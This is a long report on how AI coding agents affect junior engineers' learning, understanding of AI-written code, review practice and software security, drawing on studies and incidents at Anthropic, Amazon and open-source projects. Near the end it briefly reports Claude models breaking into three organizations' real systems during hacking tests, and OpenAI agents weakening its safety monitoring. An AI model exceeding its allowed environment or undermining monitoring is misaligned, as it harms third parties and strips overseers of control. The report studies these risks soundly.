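Several people in the study thought AI helped juniors learn. One senior said juniors could now learn build systems, the tools that turn code into a finished program, by asking an agent instead of struggling blindly. Another liked that AI let juniors make messes faster and learn from them. A junior said he learned more because he worked on more things, and two others spent the time they saved discussing design with colleagues. Some juniors asked AI basic questions because their seniors were too busy to answer them. Anthropic staff made similar claims in the company's survey.

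Others saw the opposite. One senior said juniors often told him that something was broken without suggesting a cause. Another worried that seniors would tire of reviewing so much AI-written code and let bad changes through. A junior said he can't expect AI to know the reason for a decision when that reason is in someone's head.

Twenty interviews can show how AI might help or hinder juniors, but not how often it does either. Seniors who see mainly the finished work are also poorly placed to judge how fast juniors learn. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, a teacher who saw only the code would have concluded that the students with ChatGPT knew more. The seniors may be right that juniors become useful sooner, but juniors could do so without understanding the system sooner.

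A large firm could settle the question by randomly giving half its recruits an ordinary coding agent and the other half one that asks for their reasoning before it writes code, as Russinovich and Hanselman suggest. Banning AI for one group would probably fail. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings.

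After three, six and twelve months, the firm would test everyone without AI, asking them to diagnose old failures in its own systems and explain odd design decisions, including some whose reasons are undocumented. The firm would also record how much of the system each person had worked on, to see whether working on more of it makes up for learning less from each task. Researchers can keep AI out of such a test even months later. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a semester-long trial in which students in an introductory programming course took a supervised pencil-and-paper test about six weeks after a lesson on using AI.

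The experiment would need many recruits. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between groups, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 people divided by the square of the expected gap in standard deviations. Detecting a gap of 0.74, as in the Trio trial, takes about 29 people per group. Fan recommends planning for gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 in long studies of students, because people differ so much in how they use AI. Detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 400 people per group. Shopify's internship program is big enough for such a trial, but only the interns it hires permanently would be there for the twelve-month test.

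### Becoming a senior engineer

An engineer who learns each tool a little less well might still become a good senior, since seniors also learn from outages, colleagues and years of decisions that turned out badly. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) asked whether juniors still get that experience. In March 2026 they interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight "juniors", students or recent graduates who had not yet started careers in software.

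Most of the seniors said they now used AI for work they would once have given to juniors, such as routine code, first attempts at debugging, and documentation. A startup founder had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and seen no effect on productivity. He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (roughly $70) a month. He had started out doing this kind of minor work himself, and he said nobody had worked out who would become the next seniors.

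One senior at a large electronics company disagreed. He said he could now do most of what juniors used to do, but juniors there still did and learned much the same things, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon suggest that large firms with formal training may protect juniors' work, while startups give it to whoever is cheapest. That is plausible, but evidence from one startup and one large firm is not enough to establish it.

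The students described a similar loss at university. One got the same grade in a machine learning course and a deep learning course, but he had studied much harder for the first and felt that in the second he had mainly become better at using ChatGPT. He had tried to do assignments by himself, but gave up when classmates with AI were getting nearly perfect scores. Another student said she had seen only good examples and didn't know what bad ones looked like. A senior in the study thought that knowing how work should not be done made someone senior.

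Yu and Moon recruited all their participants through their own contacts, and they say their interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. South Korea may also be an extreme case, because its big technology companies have largely stopped recruiting graduates in groups. The most important limit is that none of their juniors had a software career yet, so the study has no account from a working junior whose tasks went to AI. Nobody has followed these students to see what kind of engineers they become.

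Competitive programming offers some evidence over several years, because its contests ban AI and give each person a rating. *When the Scaffold Stays On* examines programmers' practice histories. According to Fan's summary, signs of relying on AI in practice predicted smaller gains in skill for people who used it in place of their own effort, but not for those who used it alongside their own effort. People chose how they practiced, so those who were already losing interest may have relied on AI more. Contest problems are also short and self-contained, unlike a senior engineer's hardest decisions.

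GitHub contract reviews led some large firms to buy Copilot earlier than others. Researchers could use that difference to study how AI affects learning, since no firm could randomly assign engineers to work with or without AI for five years. They would compare engineers at the earlier and later firms who joined before any of the reviews, so that AI could not have influenced who got hired. Starting in about 2028, they would test these engineers, including those who had since left, on diagnosing unfamiliar failures and judging proposed designs without AI. Promotions would be a poor measure, since a firm may promote someone for work that an agent did.

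Even this would give only a partial answer. Only a minority of firms were buying Copilot when the reviews changed, so the study would need thousands of engineers to detect a difference. It would also measure the effects of a tool that completed lines of code. Juniors who started work in 2026 with agents that write whole programs will not have five years' experience until 2031.

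## Can people understand and debug code that AI wrote?

Firms won't know until 2031 what kind of engineers their newest recruits become, but their current staff already maintain large amounts of code that agents wrote, and have to work out why when it fails. Researchers know a fair amount about how fast agents produce code and how often people later undo it, but much less about whether anyone understands it.

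### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026 into the shared code from which it builds its products. Before Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic's executives have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production, and it probably understates Claude's part because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote and the remaining lines include files that ordinary programs generated. For example, if engineers merged 1,000 lines, Anthropic might trace 820 to Claude and miss another 50 that Claude wrote, while a program generated 90 and people typed 40. The official share would be 82%, but people would have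 written only 4% of the code.

Earlier claims about the share of code written by AI were too high. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that AI had reached 90% even at Anthropic.

The newest figure, from Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), is that Claude writes about 90% of the code for a single product, Claude Code. In an interview that Willison published in July 2026, an Anthropic employee said that an internal agent lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests (proposed changes that a reviewer can accept or reject). That figure counts changes instead of lines of code, so it doesn't conflict with the other two.

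The amount of code matters as much as the share AI writes. Wang says that changes merged each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Outside the labs, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, Anthropic found.

### What Anthropic found in its own code

Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic, which also reported the fall in junior hiring, made two comparisons that are easy to confuse. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, one compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters added much more code afterward. Engineers counted as adopters from the first month in which they ran at least five agent sessions.

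The method compares each engineer with her own earlier months and subtracts whatever changed for everyone at the same time. This removes the effects of lasting differences in talent and of company-wide events such as the release of a better model. It cannot remove the effect of something that happens to one engineer just as she starts using agents. If she moved in June from repairing an old service to building a new one, she would have written more code that month even without agents, and she might have started using them then because they suit new code. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Token Runner quotes their warnings that "tool adoption is not random" and that more code is not necessarily better code.

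In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and found that first use of the agents spread mainly through social networks. Engineers who wrote more code were also more likely to keep using them. She estimates that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. But engineers who pick up a tool from colleagues often share projects and deadlines with them, so the tool's own effect is hard to isolate.

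Anthropic also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. The measures included how much of the code people deleted within 90 days, how much they deleted while fixing bugs, how often they reverted (completely undid) a change, and signs of haste, such as "TODO" notes and instructions to ignore a warning. Agents' code and people's code had similar deletion and revert rates.

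That is good evidence that agents' code at Anthropic does not break down within three months. It is weaker evidence that agents write code as well as people do, because the engineers chose which tasks to hand over. If they still hand over mostly low-stakes work that is easy to check, as they did in the 2025 survey, agents may be matching people's results only because their tasks are easier.

The comparison also cannot show whether anyone understands the code. Suppose an agent at the online shop writes code that resends a payment if the first attempt fails. This is safe only because the shop's payment company ignores a second request with the same reference number. The engineer who approves the change does not know that. The code works, so nobody deletes it within 90 days, and the change is a success on all of Anthropic's measures. Two years later the shop switches to a payment company without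 that rule, and some customers pay twice.

A low deletion rate can be a sign that nobody understands the code, since engineers may leave it alone for fear of breaking it. This may have happened with the abandoned files in Nassif and Robillard's study.

### Too much to read

Anthropic estimated that an engineer would need 424 hours to read a week of her agents' output. It counted the words Claude produced in interactive sessions and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which implies about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through 9% of them. The estimate was 12 hours for marketing and communications staff and 43 for finance and accounting staff, according to Hochstein.

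Much of the engineers' 6.4 million words never reaches the codebase, because the total includes Claude's explanations and failed attempts. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and most people read unfamiliar code far more slowly.

People's attention is also scarce. Interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person, and agents are poor at signalling which requests are urgent. Hochstein cites an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children, who can sound as desperate about an unopened juice box as about a badly cut finger. An engineer with a dozen agents waiting may therefore give her most careful thought to a request that isn't urgent.

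Engineers have responded by building tools to manage agents, writing instructions for them and watching their progress. The share of Claude sessions devoted to such work rose from 10% to 22%. Engineers now spend some of the time they once spent learning how their system behaves on learning how their agents behave. The median Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In meetings, colleagues may learn some of what they used to learn by reading one another's code, but nobody has tested that.

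### Review by machine

Wang explains that code review both catches problems before release and spreads understanding of the codebase across the team. On the Claude Code team, machines now do most of the work of catching problems. Claude tests its own change, and a second agent that has not seen the earlier work reads it. Several agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate program rates the change's risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

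The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. When that person is the author, no colleague learns about the change by reviewing it. If Claude wrote the code, the author may know little about it either. This could hurt juniors most, because they learn a system partly through review.

To check that saving time isn't lowering quality, the team tracks reverts and incidents. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If a team went from 1,000 changes a month with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, it would revert 60 changes a month instead of 50. Each change would be safer, but the engineers on call would have slightly more failures to deal with. Both measures also concern only the first job of review, catching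 faulty changes, and a team could do well on them while its members knew less and less about the code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) summarizes the team's position as saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The headline makes a stronger claim than that summary, since nobody had a complete model of a large system before AI either. Whether a team is safe without one depends on whether at least one person understands each important part, such as the payment code.

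AI reviewers may also miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the programmer paddo (2026) points out that every reviewer Anthropic describes is Claude. In his own work, he has another company's model read changes that Claude has already reviewed. His logs from five weeks contain 51 such reviews. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of them and a serious one in 29, such as a refund counted twice after a payment service responded slowly. About a quarter of its findings were false alarms.

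As paddo says, these are rough numbers from one person. A single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Still, several copies of one model probably share blind spots. A second model is a cheap way to catch more bugs. An engineer who knows how refunds work would be another independent check, and could also judge whether a finding mattered.

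### What happens to projects that adopt AI

Outside Anthropic, the results are less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared about 800 open-source projects that had started using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with a larger group of similar projects that had not. Projects that adopted Cursor added several times as much code as expected in the first month, but the extra speed was gone after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and the code's complexity, a measure of how many branches and nested conditions a reader has to follow, rose by about 40%, and both stayed higher.

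He et al. found that the extra warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down. Of the large studies, this one comes closest to measuring understanding, because complex code is harder to follow. But the tools these projects adopted are now old, and developers who started using Cursor may have been about to write a lot of code anyway.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Coding agents made engineers more productive at writing code, but less of the gain turned into finished software because review held it up. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

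Open-source developers seem to be reviewing less carefully. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan concludes that agents did not cause it. That may be right, but developers in the comparison projects could have been using AI privately, so the wider trend might still be due to AI. The only large change Awan links to agents is that pull request descriptions became 77% longer. If agents wrote those descriptions, the extra length is not evidence of what the developers understood.

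The firms may have stricter reviews because they pay people to do them. But Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces a product that reviews code, says customers report that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely.

### Changes a maintainer would accept

A code change can pass automatic tests even if an experienced engineer would reject it, for example because it repeats existing code. Early in 2026 METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to judge AI-written changes that had passed a standard coding test. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The AI agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

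FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. This grading depends on people who know what a good change to their project looks like, and a firm would need such people to judge its agents the same way.

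In an early 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. One likely reason for the slowdown was that the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects.

That result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with newer tools, in which tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and about 4% less for new recruits. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and either declined to take part or didn't submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

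The first trial's lasting lesson is that people misjudge their own work with AI. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to discount its staff's estimate that they produce about four times as much with AI. If engineers can be wrong about something as simple as how long a task took, their sense of how well they understand a codebase deserves at least as much doubt.

### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt, which some engineers call comprehension debt, is the growing gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology popularized the phrase "cognitive debt" in a 2025 study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey applied it to programming teams in early 2026, drawing on Naur's idea of a program's theory.

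Storey describes a team of students who, seven or eight weeks into a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed technical debt, meaning messy code that a team plans to clean up later. She found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions. This lack of understanding is called cognitive debt, and a team can have either kind of debt without the other. Another engineer or an agent can clean up technical debt because it is in the code, but people can reduce cognitive debt only by learning how the system works and why it was designed that way.

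When agents increase a team's output, the gap between the code it merges and the code it reads closely can grow much faster than the output does. Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines a month and has time to read 6,000 of them closely, so the gap grows by 4,000 lines a month. If agents raise its output eightfold, to 80,000 lines, and it can still read only 6,000, the gap grows by 74,000 lines a month, more than 18 times as fast. Not every line needs a reader, but at that rate a team that was coping well could lose track of its system within a few months.

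In *When AI builds itself*, one Anthropic employee says they feel unnecessary when everything works, but on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Few researchers have tested people on AI-written code that those people had accepted as their own. The experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues came closest, but both tested people within hours, on programs that one person could read in a sitting. No one seems to have published a study that tested whether engineers at a firm could explain AI-written changes they had approved months earlier.

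| Evidence | What the researchers measured | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparison of code | Deletions, reverts and signs of haste | Quality |
| Carnegie Mellon study of Cursor | Warnings and complexity | Quality, and how hard the code is to follow |
| Chen and Stratton | Time, comments and revisions in review | Effort, and perhaps quality |
| Awan | Testing, descriptions and review habits | Care |
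| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a maintainer would merge a change | Quality |
| Oertel and colleagues; Balepur and colleagues | Finding errors or answering questions about one's own code | Understanding, in small programs |

### Two failures at Anthropic

Failures in real systems show what happens when someone has to understand the code in a hurry. Anthropic described one in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Claude Code normally keeps the reasoning from earlier in a session so that Claude can remember why it did something. On March 26, 2026, the company released a change meant to speed up sessions left idle for more than an hour by clearing the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repeated itself.

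The change had passed human and AI reviews and several kinds of automated tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after the release.

Anthropic then had its AI reviewer read the faulty change again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company decided to give the reviewer access to more repositories and to have more employees use the same version of Claude Code that its customers use.

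Anthropic did not say whether Claude wrote the change, though Claude probably did, given how much of Claude Code it writes. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the service that connects it to the model, and the model's reasoning. Engineers who write all their code by hand also make mistakes of this kind, and the people who reviewed this change missed the bug. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code is unusually hard to debug, but better evidence that a change can pass many layers of review without anyone understanding how the parts interact.

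Debugging went much better in the other failure. *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

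Claude could make the training jobs crash on demand, so it could test each guess and discard the wrong ones. In the other case, Anthropic's staff had trouble making the bug appear at all. That difference probably mattered a great deal. Agents are likely to be excellent at debugging failures they can reproduce, and engineers already rely on them for it. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, fixing errors and making sense of existing code were the most common uses of Claude. When a failure is hard to reproduce, someone has to guess what might be wrong before there is anything to test, and knowing the system's history helps.

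What people learn from a repair also matters. Once Claude had found the debugging option, the engineer could turn it off, which restored the jobs whether or not anyone found out why the option caused the crash. A firm that debugs everything this way will fix outages quickly but learn little from them.

Anthropic's automated reviewer might prevent some failures. When the company tested it on past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. Someone would still have had to diagnose the other two-thirds after release.

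### Amazon's outages

The best-known outages linked to AI happened at Amazon, and the company disputes much of what the press reported. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its retail engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note for the meeting listed changes made with generative AI among the contributing factors. Earlier that month, Amazon's shopping site had been down for nearly six hours. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve changes made with AI.

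Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said that in that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, the outage is a better example of how a firm can lose knowledge than of bad AI-written code. Someone at Amazon presumably knew that the wiki was wrong, but the engineer who trusted the tool's wiki-based advice did not. A colleague who had worked on the system for years might have recognized the advice as out of date, which is an argument for the sign-off.

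Senior sign-off works only if the senior engineer knows the system and has time to think about the change. If agents help each junior produce three times as many changes, the seniors have three times as many to approve and may start to skim. Sign-off by seniors also doesn't cover the changes they make themselves with AI in systems that are new to them. A firm that relies on sign-off needs a steady supply of senior engineers.

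### Separating understanding from quality

Most of these studies cannot separate the effects of understanding from those of code quality, because the code and people's knowledge of it change together. A firm could separate them by keeping the code the same and varying only what people do with it. Agents would write and test several hundred changes to internal tools, where failures would do little harm. The firm would randomly assign each change to one of two procedures. In one, the responsible engineer would approve it after the usual AI review. In the other, she would also have to read it and explain to a colleague how it works and what could break it. To keep the code the same, she would list any problems she noticed instead of fixing them, and the firm would fix serious ones under either procedure.

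Three months later, researchers would introduce faults into copies of the tools and time how long the engineers took to find the cause. The engineers would use agents for half the faults and work without them on the rest. The researchers would use reverts and ordinary incidents to measure code quality, which should be about the same for both procedures. Any difference in how quickly engineers found the faults would come from how well they understood the code.

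If reading the code did not help engineers who had agents, a firm that was sure of keeping access to the agents could reasonably stop reading most of it. If reading helped only when the agents were unavailable, it would be a precaution against losing access to them. If it helped even with agents, firms that skip it would handle every outage less well.

The firm would then have to weigh the benefit against the time. If reading and explaining a change takes 20 minutes, and one change in 200 later causes a failure, doing this for every change takes about 67 hours per failure, which is hard to justify unless outages are very expensive. But if the riskiest tenth of changes cause half the failures, reading only those takes about 13 hours for each failure they cause, which a shop that loses sales whenever its payment system is down might accept.

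## Can a firm with fewer trained engineers secure its systems?

An online shop learns within minutes that its payment system is down, because customers complain. But it may take months to learn that someone is copying customers' details, because everything still works. Engineers therefore can't rely on failures to find security problems. They have to know beforehand where an attacker could get in and what he could do next.

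To secure the old server that carries one bank's payments, for example, an engineer needs to know whether anyone outside the shop can reach it and which other systems trust it. A system that trusts the server acts on its requests without further checks. The bank does this, so anyone who took over the server could pose as the shop. This forgotten machine with a full disk is therefore one of the most sensitive the shop owns.

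She also has to know which unusual settings are deliberate. Suppose an automatic scan reports that the server handles only one bank's traffic and that it accepts remote logins from an address nobody recognizes. The bank's rule requires the first setting, and the second is left over from a contractor who finished years ago. She has to close the contractor's way in but keep the bank setting, because the payments would stop without it.

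### Flaws in AI-written and human-written code

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared how often people and AI models write code that appears to contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects, had three AI models write their own versions from the same descriptions, and scanned the code for insecure patterns. Those models are now very old, so they also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 difficult tasks.

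In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests to real projects for eight kinds of insecure pattern. Coding agents opened most of the pull requests, between December 2024 and July 2025, and people opened the rest.

| Code examined | Author of the AI code | Flagged in people's code | Flagged in AI's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | Three older models | 5.6% | 5.7% to 8.0% |
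| Java functions | Three older models | 3.0% | 6.1% to 19.6% |
| C functions | Three older models | 8.9% | 6.7% to 9.4% |
| 600 difficult functions | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Pull requests in real projects | Five coding agents | 4.6% | 2.9% |

In C, the older models made fewer serious errors than people did, mostly because they made fewer mistakes in handling memory. They did worse than people in Python and Java. Claude Opus 4.8 was clearly worse than people only in Python. But Improta's team picked the difficult tasks because the older models did badly on them, which biases the comparison against any newer model that tends to make the same mistakes.

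Kraishan's result points the other way, partly because agents left fewer passwords in their code. His agents could read the project and test their work, while Improta's models had only a short description. Engineers may also have kept the sensitive tasks for themselves, as in Anthropic's comparison. Claude Code's pull requests had the highest rate, 9.5%, but were about eight times the usual size.

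Kraishan's lower rate would not guarantee a safer system because, as with reverts, the total number of flaws can rise while the rate falls. At his rates, the total would rise if agents led a firm to merge over 60% more changes. Neither study confirmed that an attacker could use the flaws it counted, and a scanner that matches known patterns would not detect that a bank's systems trust an old server.

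### Whether newer models write safer code

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families, including OpenAI's and Google's but not Anthropic's, over three successive releases. Each model wrote programs for 119 small tasks, and the researchers then attacked those programs. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and resisted attack than the first ones did, but no family closed the gap between code that works and code that is also secure. The newest OpenAI and Google models also made some memory and arithmetic errors that their predecessors had avoided, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade is safer in every respect.

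Agents working on larger tasks did much worse. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had agents rewrite it. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks, ranging from one function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. The six agents wrote working code in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the original attack in 25%.

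That 25% shows that ordinary tests would pass a lot of insecure code. In one task, an agent had to write a feature that imports files. It read them with a library's default method, which lets an uploaded file choose what kinds of object the program creates. The code passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Two other agents used the same library's safe option. The 25% doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because each task starts from a place where an earlier version of the code was vulnerable.

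The results also varied by type of flaw. The six agents' attempts were secure about 34% of the time when the defense was a memory check that careful programmers include anyway. The rate was 18% when the code had to restrict who could do something, 2% when it had to refuse to contact certain addresses, and under 1% when it had to withhold information. The last three defenses depend on rules that nobody had told the agents. An engineer new to the project might have missed them too, so someone at the firm has to know the rules and state them.

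Reminding agents about security helps with much of the rest. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from about 25% to 46%. Two other agents gained about 16 points each, and a fourth gained one point. Even with the reminder, the agents rarely withheld the information or refused the addresses that they should have.

Agents also copy vulnerabilities from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. On average, five agents wrote secure code about 35 percentage points less often when the similar code was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%, and the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also copied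 unsafe code.

When the researchers asked three of these agents to review their own flawed code, they identified the flaw about 70% of the time. Unprompted, three of the five agents never warned about the flaw when they finished, and the best one did so in 12% of cases. A firm can therefore catch many copied flaws by asking agents to review their code. It can do better if someone who knows which old code is unsafe repairs it before agents copy it. Letting agents work without review is risky in an old system with a lot of unsafe code.

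### AI searches for vulnerabilities

The same models are very good at finding flaws in code that people wrote. The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data with billions of installations. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how AI changed the vulnerability reports he receives in his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). At first many were invented, including one that described a function that did not exist and a crash that had not happened. He stopped paying rewards for reports early in 2026, when fewer than 5% of them were real vulnerabilities.

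*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 16% were real by April. By October Stenberg was getting many good reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has also confirmed and fixed vulnerabilities that AI found. This is strong evidence that a firm with few security specialists can now find flaws it would once have missed.

The firm still has to decide which findings matter. Stenberg says AI is great at finding bugs but weak at judging whether they are security problems. For example, a bug that crashes a program on a malformed file may be harmless if the program reads only files it created, but serious if it reads files from strangers, so the person judging the report has to know where the files come from. He says each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer because he can't dismiss them at a glance. Repairing a confirmed vulnerability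 is usually quick.

Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports, most of them about ordinary bugs, sent to 101 open-source projects up to September 2026. Reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% of all reports in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about five percentage points a quarter. But maintainers had not ruled on 62% of the 396 bugs that AI had discovered, compared with about 43% of all reports. Nearly all the AI discoveries came in 2026, so some were undecided because they were new.

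Maintainers also took fewer steps to investigate AI-discovered bugs. They rejected 24% of the AI-written programs meant to demonstrate a bug, compared with 5% of the others. People who report bugs can make them easier to investigate. Liu's team submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs after checking that each one was reproducible and taking responsibility for follow-up. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not yet decided on 14.

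That kind of checking takes people. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey cited in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

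A company can pay people to do this work and limit how many scans it runs, but it may still fall behind. Suppose AI tools report 30 possible vulnerabilities a week in the online shop's systems, and each takes four hours to assess. That is 120 hours of work a week, enough to occupy three engineers full-time. If only two engineers know the systems well enough, they can assess 20 reports a week, and after ten weeks 100 are waiting. If 16% of those are real, as at curl in April, the shop has 16 genuine vulnerabilities that nobody has assessed.

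Attackers can use the same tools, which makes the delay more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects have less time to release a fix. Firms that use open-source components then have to install the fixed versions. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are also adding to that work.

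### Who checks the repairs

AI could also do more of the repairs. *SecProbe* (2026) tested whether frontier agents could find vulnerabilities and fix them without breaking the program. The best agent fully succeeded in 28% of runs, though the agents often partly succeeded. These tasks were harder than Stenberg's quick repairs because the agents first had to discover the problem. The results still suggest that a firm needs someone who can tell a full repair from a partial one.

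Reviewers treat AI's security work with suspicion. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that maintainers merged 62% of agents' security pull requests, compared with 79% of those by people in the same projects. But this suspicion doesn't reliably catch unsafe patches. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers often merged AI patches containing well-known weaknesses, while many rejections were for reasons such as missing tests or inactive discussions. The paradox of supervision applies here because reviewers need to know about a weakness to recognize it in a patch.

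### Anthropic's mistaken test environment

Even an AI lab with many experienced engineers can be wrong about what is exposed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests ran in an environment managed by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic found the three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed a fourth by September.

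There is no evidence that Anthropic's cut in junior hiring caused this. TechSpot reports that the set-up resulted from a misunderstanding, and experienced people at two companies can misunderstand each other. But Anthropic was wrong about which of its systems could reach the outside world, and it repeated the mistake in its instructions to the models. A simple check, such as trying to open a public website from inside the environment before each test, might have caught the mistake, but only if somebody had seen a need to check.

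Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. In that case the testers had deliberately given Claude internet access, so it is not an example of a lab misunderstanding its own set-up.

Anthropic has since asked METR to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff, so people outside the company will check its account. Firms also need employees who can do such checks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a reason for those employees to be able to check without relying on the agents.

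### Routine flaws and unusual ones

AI will probably make routine code safer at many firms. Newer models make fewer security mistakes, a reminder about security or a second review removes many of the rest, and different models make different mistakes. In Wu's tests, at least one of the six agents wrote secure code in 44% of the tasks, while the best single agent did so in 25%. A firm that pays for such checks could have fewer ordinary flaws than when people wrote all its code, even with a smaller staff.

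The firm would be weaker on security findings that depend on knowledge of the firm itself, such as whether a login setting is still required. If agents handle every routine finding, engineers may also be out of practice when an unusual one comes up, as Bainbridge's plant operators were.

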